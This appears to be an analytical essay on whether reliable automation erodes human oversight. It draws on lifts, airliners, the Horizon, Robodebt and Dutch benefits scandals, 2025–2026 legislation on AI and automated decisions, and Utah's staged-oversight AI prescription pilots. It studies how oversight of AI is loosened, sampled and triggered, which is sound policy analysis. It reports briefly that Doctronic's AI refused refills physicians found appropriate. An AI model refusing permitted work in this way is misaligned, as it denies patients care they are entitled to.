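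Owners had a strong financial motive to automate, whatever their passengers felt. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 operators, and its managers expected to recover the cost within five years. That works out to a saving of a little over $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed.

There is no sign that removing lift operators caused much harm. Lifts and escalators kill about 30 people a year in the United States, but many of them are workers who install or repair the machines, and an operator in the car couldn't have saved them. Cities also kept inspecting lifts after the operators left. Demand for operators fell because the machines worked. Taken together, these facts make this a justified reduction in oversight rather than erosion. The evidence on what passengers wanted is mostly anecdotal, however, because nobody polled them in 1950.

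### Airliners kept their second pilot

Many early jet airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The Boeing 737 of the late 1960s was far more automated than earlier airliners, yet Boeing still required a crew of three. ALPA, the main American pilots' union, says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that its own policy was part of the reason. The union argued that a third person was a safeguard if a pilot fell ill or the workload suddenly rose, for example when an instrument failed.

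The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a new airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified for a crew of two. The pilots had planned a walkout for 2 March 1981 but called it off after an agreement that led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. In July, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two people could fly the aircraft safely and that the certification had been proper.

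ALPA fought two-person crews and lost, though it now says that it accepted them only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. The union's pressure was still useful because it forced an independent body to examine the safety case before the smaller crew became normal. The pilots had jobs at stake, and the inquiry let the government test their safety argument separately from that interest. At the benefits office, nobody as powerful as the union asked for an inquiry before the manager moved the caseworkers to the phones.

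Flying became much safer in the decades after 1981. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so the improvement doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer was harmless, but nobody has found a rise in accidents that would suggest it was harmful.

Manufacturers have since proposed going further, with "extended minimum-crew operations" in which one pilot would fly the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. According to the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, they argue that cockpits are already so highly automated that one person can manage for long periods. They see this as a possible step towards having only one pilot on board. The manufacturers are using the machine's good performance to argue for less human oversight, as the erosion argument predicts.

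EASA asked whether the new arrangement would be as safe as two pilots flying together, and concluded that, with current cockpit designs, this "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, the resting colleague might be groggy on waking, and nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's decisions while the colleague rested. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead with single-pilot flying. NASA research described by Werfelman (2018) supports EASA's caution, as it found that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal situations.

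EASA kept the second pilot because nobody had shown that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe. It didn't find that doing so was dangerous, and its test didn't require it to. A good record could hardly have settled the matter, because aircraft certification rules aim to keep catastrophic system failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is several decades of flying by all the world's airlines.

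Demand for a second pilot has therefore survived very good automation, but it is less clear who is demanding one. Part of the demand comes from the law. *Single-pilot airline operations* quotes a British rule that requires at least two pilots on any public transport aeroplane weighing more than 5,700 kilograms. The pilots' union ALPA campaigns to keep such rules, and its *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a survey in which nearly 80 per cent of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. That question was about planes flown from the ground, not planes with one pilot on board, and the union had an obvious reason to publicise the answer. Passengers have also never had to choose between a second pilot and a cheaper ticket.

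Aviation has other advantages that a benefits office lacks. A crash can kill many people at once and make the news around the world. Rich and poor passengers on the same plane face much the same risk, and so do the pilots.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

Sub-postmasters run most of Britain's post offices as small businesses, and their contracts generally made them repay any money missing from the accounts. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now notorious for showing shortfalls that didn't exist.

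Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 guarded against faulty computer evidence in English courts. Anyone who wanted to use a computer's records as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made them inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the records.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked prosecutors about this rule in 1995. The Post Office replied that it was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. The commission concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. It accepted a legal scholar's view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed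 the section in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, a defendant needed only a little evidence to overturn the presumption. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, held the evidence. Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about the system. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Post Office was the supposed victim in these cases and usually also the prosecutor, since it could bring cases without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

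Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters or their staff a year. Computer Weekly says the prosecution rate then rose by 766 per cent, which implies about 52 a year. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

A jump like that could have been a warning. Instead, according to a description quoted in infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, which made the next defendant harder to believe.

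Courts could have made the same mistake with much better software. Suppose a system balances the accounts of 12,000 branches every month and wrongly shows a shortfall in one account out of 10,000, or about 14 a year. If real thefts continue at the old rate of six a year, 14 out of 20 accused sub-postmasters will be innocent. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time, but the jury would need to know how often it is right when it shows a shortfall.

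Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, because courts had not applied it strictly. In the early 1990s, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that a store detective could vouch for a shop's computerised tills without being a computer expert. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial, so the Post Office could probably have found somebody to vouch for Horizon. Still, the old rule would have made the prosecution produce such a witness in every contested case and given defence lawyers a reason to ask about known faults.

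The sub-postmasters restored scrutiny themselves when a group of 555 sued the Post Office. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner, said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. Most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when ITV showed a drama about the scandal. As Computer Weekly points out, the drama revealed nothing new, but it took the story to millions of people. Within five months Parliament had passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions. Ministers had known the facts for years without acting so quickly, which suggests that they responded more to public attention than to evidence.

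### The presumption after Horizon

The legal presumption that computers work correctly has proved harder to overturn than the convictions. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed that April, pointed out that section 69 might now cover every text message and email in a case. It proposed a narrower rule for software-generated evidence, such as accounts, and suggested excluding breathalyser readings. The ministry also worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow trials.

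In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the proposal. In March she proposed a milder version, which would have let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but required them to satisfy themselves that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew that too. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister and believed that the minister would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

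He also read out comparisons that the minister had sent him. In France, prosecutors must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered; in Germany, a system must pass formal tests before a court relies on its output; and India has a strict procedure for authenticating evidence. He noted that these countries' criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". This is a good answer to the worry about delay, although we can't tell from a one-line summary of a country's law how strictly its courts apply it.

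The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) listed a modest proposal for rules to "encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions" for hearsay evidence from computers, which would leave the presumption in place. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed in June, included no such rules and made no change to the part on hearsay. The presumption was still the law six and a half years after the High Court judgment.

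The Post Office was meanwhile opposing an appeal over Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. There are fewer than 30 Capture cases, so the victims have far less influence than the 555 who sued over Horizon.

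### Robodebt in Australia

Australians on some benefits have to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government's welfare agency compared those reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no other evidence, the software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

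Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only when she is out of work, and correctly reports no income for those fortnights. The software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. It then issues a demand for her to repay benefits she was entitled to. This method is accurate for people with steady wages but not for people such as seasonal workers.

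Staff had previously looked into mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records, and had completed about 20,000 reviews a year. Automation raised that to about 20,000 a week. The people who received the letters now had to find payslips that could be several years old, and many paid because they couldn't find them.

According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, government lawyers warned in 2014, before there were any results, that averaging didn't fit the law. Ministers went ahead with a plan that would save A$1.7 billion by the budget's estimate.

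Individual appeals did little to stop Robodebt. In 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, began ruling that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency accepted its losses in these cases without appealing, so no higher court could set a precedent, and the agency kept sending letters to everyone else.

The scheme stopped after Deanna Amato, with the help of a legal aid organisation, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action followed, and when the court approved the settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission reported in 2023, after a change of government.

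### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials kept people involved throughout, and the harm was just as serious. The tax authority pays parents childcare benefits in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to them. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official got no explanation of why the model had picked them.

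People were mostly responsible for what happened next. Officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes such as a missing signature, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Politicians had been calling for tougher action after a fraud scandal in 2013, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. Automation helped decide whom the authority would investigate, but a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm, starting before the model existed.

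The parents spent years seeking redress. A lawyer who represented some of them complained to the national ombudsman, who criticised the treatment of 232 families in a 2017 report. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 victims.

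| Case | How good the system was | What happened to the human role | Harm that followed | Who restored oversight | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Good, once engineers had solved levelling and heavy traffic | Operators left; passengers got a stop button | Little that an operator would have prevented | Nobody needed to | – |
| Airliners | Very good | Flight engineers left; two pilots stayed | No sign of any | Regulators and unions never gave it up | – |
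| Horizon | Faulty | Courts stopped requiring proof that it worked | Hundreds of wrongful convictions | Sub-postmasters, through the High Court | About 20 years; presumption unchanged in mid-2026 |
| Robodebt | Wrong for irregular earners | Staff stopped checking mismatches | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | Claimants and legal aid lawyers | About 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Opaque and discriminatory | Officials stayed but couldn't see the reasons for a score | More than 40,000 recognised victims | Parents, a lawyer, the ombudsman, MPs and journalists | About 6 years from the first use of the model |

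### Misplaced trust is not erosion

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt worked well, and the people who dealt with them knew it. Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon from its early years, and benefit claimants protested against Robodebt as soon as the letters arrived in large numbers. Their demand for oversight was strong, but they lacked the power to get it from institutions that held the evidence, collected the money and decided what counted as an error. The two cases therefore don't prove that people stop checking machines that work well.

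The timing also rules out Horizon's performance as the reason for the legal change. The Post Office asked for a weaker rule in 1995, four years before it began installing the system. In both this case and the Australian one, a powerful body removed a check because it hindered something the body wanted. The Post Office wanted easier prosecutions, and the Australian government wanted savings.

The visible competence of computers may still have played an indirect part in the Horizon case. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, writing for the Bar Council, suggests that because computers do such impressive things, people naturally assume they are reliable and see no point in questioning them in court. If he is right, the good performance of other computers led people to trust a faulty one. Thimbleby offers this as an explanation of how people think, not as a finding, but the Law Commission's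 reasoning that errors would usually be obvious gives it some support.

Managers also saw results that looked like success. Horizon produced convictions and repayments, and Robodebt recovered money. Both did so partly because innocent people couldn't defend themselves, which can make a system look error-free to head office.

Lifts and airliners are better tests of the erosion argument because their automation worked well. People did not give up oversight they still needed in either case. The public accepted lifts without operators, and regulators kept a second pilot because nobody had shown that one was enough. This counts against the idea that competence always erodes oversight. But lift and airliner accidents are hard to hide and could happen to anyone.

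None of these five cases is the best test of the argument, which would be a system that performs excellently on average but does lasting, unnoticed harm to a small group while everyone else loses interest in checking it. The five cases can't show how common such systems are, because the three scandals came to light only after hundreds or thousands of victims had found each other. Software like the benefits office's might run for decades without a lawsuit.

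## Do laws loosen because AI performs well, or for other reasons?

Horizon's performance couldn't explain why English courts stopped asking for proof that computers worked. Today's laws on human control may also be changing for reasons that have little to do with how well AI works. Human review costs money, governments want growth, states fear falling behind their rivals, and companies lobby. If these pressures explain the changes, rules would loosen even where AI performs badly, and that wouldn't be a case of strong performance eroding support for oversight.

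A government's stated reasons for a law are imperfect evidence of why it passed the law, since a minister who wants to please an industry will probably talk about growth. The law's wording and timing can be better evidence.

### Britain drops a general ban

Britain kept Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation after it left the EU. The article did not let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or the law authorised it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this rule on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

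The ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In most other cases, an organisation can leave a significant decision entirely to software if it tells the people affected, lets them give their views and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The law has therefore replaced a check before the decision with an appeal after it, which helps only people who know to ask for one.

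The Act also closes a loophole that worried Green. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't escape the rules by employing someone to click "approve". But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, decide what counts as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision doesn't count if an officer had that opportunity but didn't use it.

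The government's reasons were mostly economic. It called the change a "more permissive framework", according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. PPC Land's *UK modernizes data protection with new automated decision framework* gives the aims as economic growth and modern digital government, and a guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* on the business advice site nibusinessinfo also lists simpler rules and help for the police. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, from the law firm Travers Smith, comes closest to an argument from performance, noting that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent. But the benefit of speed is mainly economic, and software can be consistently wrong, as Robodebt was.

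Section 80 also contains no accuracy requirement. A lender whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in five has the same freedom as a lender whose software wrongly refuses one in a thousand. If good performance had been the reason for the change, Parliament might have been expected to require some proof of it. A government task force on growth and deregulation had also recommended removing Article 22 in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the recent surge in AI's abilities can't have inspired the proposal. Performance could still have been a motive, because narrow algorithms already outperformed people at some tasks by then.

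### The EU eases one rule and postpones another

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part covered data protection, including Article 22, and the other covered the AI Act.

The Commission's main proposed change to Article 22 concerned the exception for contracts. A bank can let software alone decide on a loan if this is necessary for the contract, but on a strict reading it never is, because the bank could employ a loan officer. The law firm Arendt explains in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* that under the proposal, the exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal also abandoned the article's basic structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

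National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, then retreated from the proposal. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise dropped the weakening of Article 22. A second compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but brought back part of the change in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read the law. Under that recital, the bank wouldn't have to show that only software could make the decision.

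The Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. Lexie White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in early December.

Governments defended the package as a way to cut costs and compete. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, traces it to the 2024 Draghi report, which warned that complex laws were holding back innovation and growth. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, complained that the Commission had called the changes merely technical and had done no impact assessment. A case based on performance would have needed an assessment of how often automated decisions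 are wrong and how often human reviewers correct them.

Business groups wanted the Council to go further. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat from simplifying data rules a step in completely the wrong direction. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) accused the Council of giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Industry clearly applied pressure, but on Article 22 it had won only part of what the Commission first offered.

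The other half of the package is already law. The AI Act's duty of human oversight was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and decisions on public benefits, but it now starts 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the pressure to finish before the original deadline. The Council gave its final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

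The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is unrelated to how well AI performs. The duty remains, but a benefits office in the EU can run its software for another 16 months before the duty applies.

### Capability as a reason for control in the United States

American policy has been moving towards more control. An executive order in June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The framework is formally voluntary and requires no licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI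 also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In this case, the government used export controls, which are meant to keep technology out of the wrong hands abroad, to hold back an American company. This suggests that rivalry between states doesn't always loosen rules. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how much a model's test results affect its release.

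*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a government testing centre require the companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and such a requirement could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

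Supporters of these rules cite AI's growing capabilities and its failures as reasons for control. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, arguing that AI was advancing rapidly and that regulation had to keep pace without undermining American innovation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards, citing that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts. Economic growth and competition with other countries were reasons to keep the rules light.

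The bills have also become stronger. A draft by Trahan and Obernolte in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws. But bills have no effect until they pass, and Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 had reached the House floor.

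### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. If that is the only objection, it will weaken as the models improve. Most participants in the drone experiment similarly accepted an autonomous drone once it was modestly safer. Better performance does less to weaken the objection to mass surveillance, because more accurate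 surveillance is no less intrusive.

The Pentagon argued that it should have the authority to use the models for any lawful purpose, without a private supplier setting limits on military operations. In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

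The government won with an argument about who controls the models, not whether they are accurate enough to choose targets. That argument removed a supplier's limit on automation, and it would apply equally to a mediocre model.

| Change | Effect on human control | Performance | Cost or growth | Rivalry or security | Industry pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | Looser | Minor: speed and consistency | Main reason given | Help for the police | Unclear |
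| EU, Article 22 | Looser if adopted | None given | Main reason given | Part of "competitiveness" | Employers wanted more loosening |
| EU, AI Act | Later | None given | Lower compliance costs, along with missing standards | Part of "competitiveness" | Unclear |
| US order and bills | Tighter | Capability and failures were reasons to tighten | A reason for lighter rules | Pushed both ways | AI money on both sides |
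| Pentagon dispute | Removes a supplier's limits | Anthropic doubted reliability | None given | Main reason given | The supplier wanted limits |

### Why a small group can beat a large one

National polls show large majorities for human control of AI, so it may seem surprising that rules ever loosen. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a large group can lose to a small one even when it has more at stake. Suppose a group would gain *V* in total from a law, one member would get a share *F* of that gain, and a campaign for the law costs *C*. That member will pay for the campaign alone only if

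*F* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a rule requiring human review is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people, or $1 billion in total, and costs ten companies $50 million each, so its benefits are twice its costs. If a campaign for or against the rule costs $20 million, any one of the companies would profit from funding the opposing campaign by itself, but no citizen would spend $20 million to gain $10. The public could fund a campaign if everyone gave 20 cents, but each person can reason that 20 cents won't decide the outcome and that they will benefit from the rule whether or not they pay.

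Olson thought large groups overcome this problem mainly by compelling people to contribute or by offering members benefits that others don't get. Unions can do both, which helps explain why drivers have been better organised than passengers. Public regulators are another solution, since taxpayers fund them whether or not anyone is paying attention. Europe's data protection authorities criticised the omnibus in detail, and the Council's presidency drew on their advice in drafting its compromise.

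The 2026 midterm elections tested the power of a small, rich group of AI companies, executives and investors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from this group to political groups tied to the industry. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

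Not all of that money was spent against regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light rules and a national law that overrides the states. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost a Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected oversight.

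The AI industry gained little from its spending in the general election. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that claims of a high success rate can mislead because they include races that the crypto and AI groups' candidates were always going to win. Most of the groups' money in competitive races backed losers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

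*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that much of the voters' anger was about data centres. Someone can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bill and have no opinion on who should check a benefits decision. The groups' advertising also avoided arguments about AI's merits. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If the companies believed that AI's good performance had won voters over, they would presumably have advertised it.

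Olson's argument applies better to decisions that never reach a ballot. A bank's lawyers will read a recital to Article 22 that few voters ever will. An organised group can also get its way by preventing a vote or drafting the bill itself, and even a company that campaigns for regulation has an interest in what the regulation contains. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and better for the company's business than for safety. Anthropic later promised to rewrite its wording on state laws.

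### How performance raises the price of a human

AI performance can still matter when everyone talks about cost, because the fewer mistakes the software makes, the more it costs to correct each one through human review. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office costs £30 an hour and takes ten minutes to read a file. Reading all 10,000 claims then costs £50,000 a month. With the old software, caseworkers corrected 500 errors, at £100 each. With the current software they correct 25, at £2,000 each, not counting the harm from correct decisions that they wrongly change.

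The wage bill hasn't risen, but the manager can now truthfully say that the office can't afford to read every file. The recorded reason would be cost, even though each correction became twenty times as expensive because the software improved. Competition strengthens the effect. While automated lending is unreliable, a bank loses little by keeping human reviewers. Once it works, a rival without reviewers can offer cheaper loans in minutes, and the first bank will have a new reason to lobby against the rule that requires reviewers.

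An average cost per correction can also hide a cheap check worth keeping. Reading only the 120 claims from seasonal workers would cost £600 a month and correct 20 errors, at £30 each, less than a third of what a correction used to cost. A manager who knows only the £2,000 average will cut this check along with the rest. Oversight would then erode without anyone having to call the software trustworthy.

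AI performance is hard to dismiss as an indirect cause of loosening in the British and European cases, because a government that expects automation to produce growth must assume that it works reasonably well. But good performance can't be necessary for loosening, as Robodebt showed.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The reasons given in official documents can't settle the matter, so researchers would need to find cases where strong AI performance and high cost pressure don't occur together. They could look in Britain, where the legal limits loosened for many organisations on the same day, and record which lenders, insurers and employers remove their human reviewers over the next few years. If performance drives the change, organisations with low error rates in independent audits should remove reviewers first, whereas if cost drives it, those with the largest wage bills or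 longest queues should do so first, however accurate their software. Similar firms in the EU, where Article 22 still applies, could be a comparison group.

An experiment could test lawmakers in the same way. Researchers could give legislators or their staff a realistic proposal to end human review of benefits decisions, and randomly vary the software's error rate, the money saved, whether a rival country had already made the change, and whether a major employer supported it. Researchers can rarely vary these factors separately in a real bill. Some of the systems should have a low average error rate but a high rate for one group. If lawmakers were as willing to end review for those systems as for systems that were accurate for everyone, they would be overlooking preventable harm because the software performed well on average.

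Reversals could also show why an office dropped human review. If it did so because the software worked well, news of serious errors should bring the reviewers back. If it did so to save money, the reviewers are more likely to stay away until a court intervenes or the budget grows. Robodebt fits the second pattern, since adverse tribunal rulings didn't stop it and a Federal Court case did.

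## Ways to keep oversight when failures are rare

Waiting for a court to restore oversight is slow and expensive. There are cheaper ways to keep or regain some control over a system that seldom fails. Regulators of medicine, airports, airlines and nuclear plants already use most of them, so there is some evidence on how they work and go wrong.

### Loosening in stages

In autumn 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system writes new acne prescriptions without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO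 AI in Oncology, 2026), the system, made by Nolla Health, can choose only among preapproved treatments for the skin and doesn't treat severe acne.

Under this design, oversight falls only as evidence accumulates, on a schedule that officials set before the system had impressed anyone. But 500 cases are not much evidence. By the rule of three, 500 prescriptions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 600 failures in the next 100,000. There is much less evidence on unusual patients. For example, the AI is supposed to turn away anyone who is pregnant. If 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant and the AI turns away all 10, it could still miss a quarter of pregnant patients in the long run.

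The AI doesn't need a perfect record to advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the standard as at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" (conditions, such as pregnancy, that should make the AI refuse). Agreement is a weak measure of accuracy, since prison staff in Catalonia almost always agreed with software whose warnings were usually wrong.

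Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows another problem with agreement. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician disagreed, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one physician thought the renewal appropriate. So physicians often disagree with each other, and agreement with one of them can't show whether an AI makes a serious mistake once in 20 cases or once in 2,000. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

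Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28 per cent of prescriptions, and physicians thought it too cautious in 31 per cent of those cases. The company said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians checked. Under a staged scheme, a substantially changed system should go back at least one stage.

Utah has improved one part of the Doctronic pilot. The pilot was going to loosen oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. This prevents a good record on common drugs from loosening oversight of rare ones that have had few prescriptions. A similar rule would have helped the seasonal workers in the benefits office.

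### What would tighten it again

In the Utah pilots, a company must tell the state within 24 hours about a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. These triggers should work for sudden, obvious failures if the company notices and reports them, but they are less suited to a slow decline in performance.

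An automatic trigger for slow decline is hard to design. Suppose full review returned whenever agreement in a monthly sample of 100 prescriptions fell below 95 per cent. Nolla says that physicians agree with its AI about 96 per cent of the time. If that rate is accurate and stays the same, chance alone would set off the trigger in about one month in five. A larger sample would produce fewer false alarms but take more of physicians' time, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes four minutes over each case, one review costs $10, about two months of that fee.

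Sampling is also slow to find rare harm. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and physicians check a tenth of all prescriptions, a dangerous one will take ten months on average to turn up in the sample, and the pilot lasts twelve months.

### Permits that an agency can narrow

An agency can react faster when a company needs its ongoing permission to operate. California's motor vehicle regulator, for example, removed freeways from Waymo's permit without a new law. Utah can end its agreements with companies at any time and for any reason, and they expire after 12 months unless the state extends them. The expiry date helps with the political problem because people who want to keep an exemption have to ask for an extension, and the old rule returns if the state does nothing.

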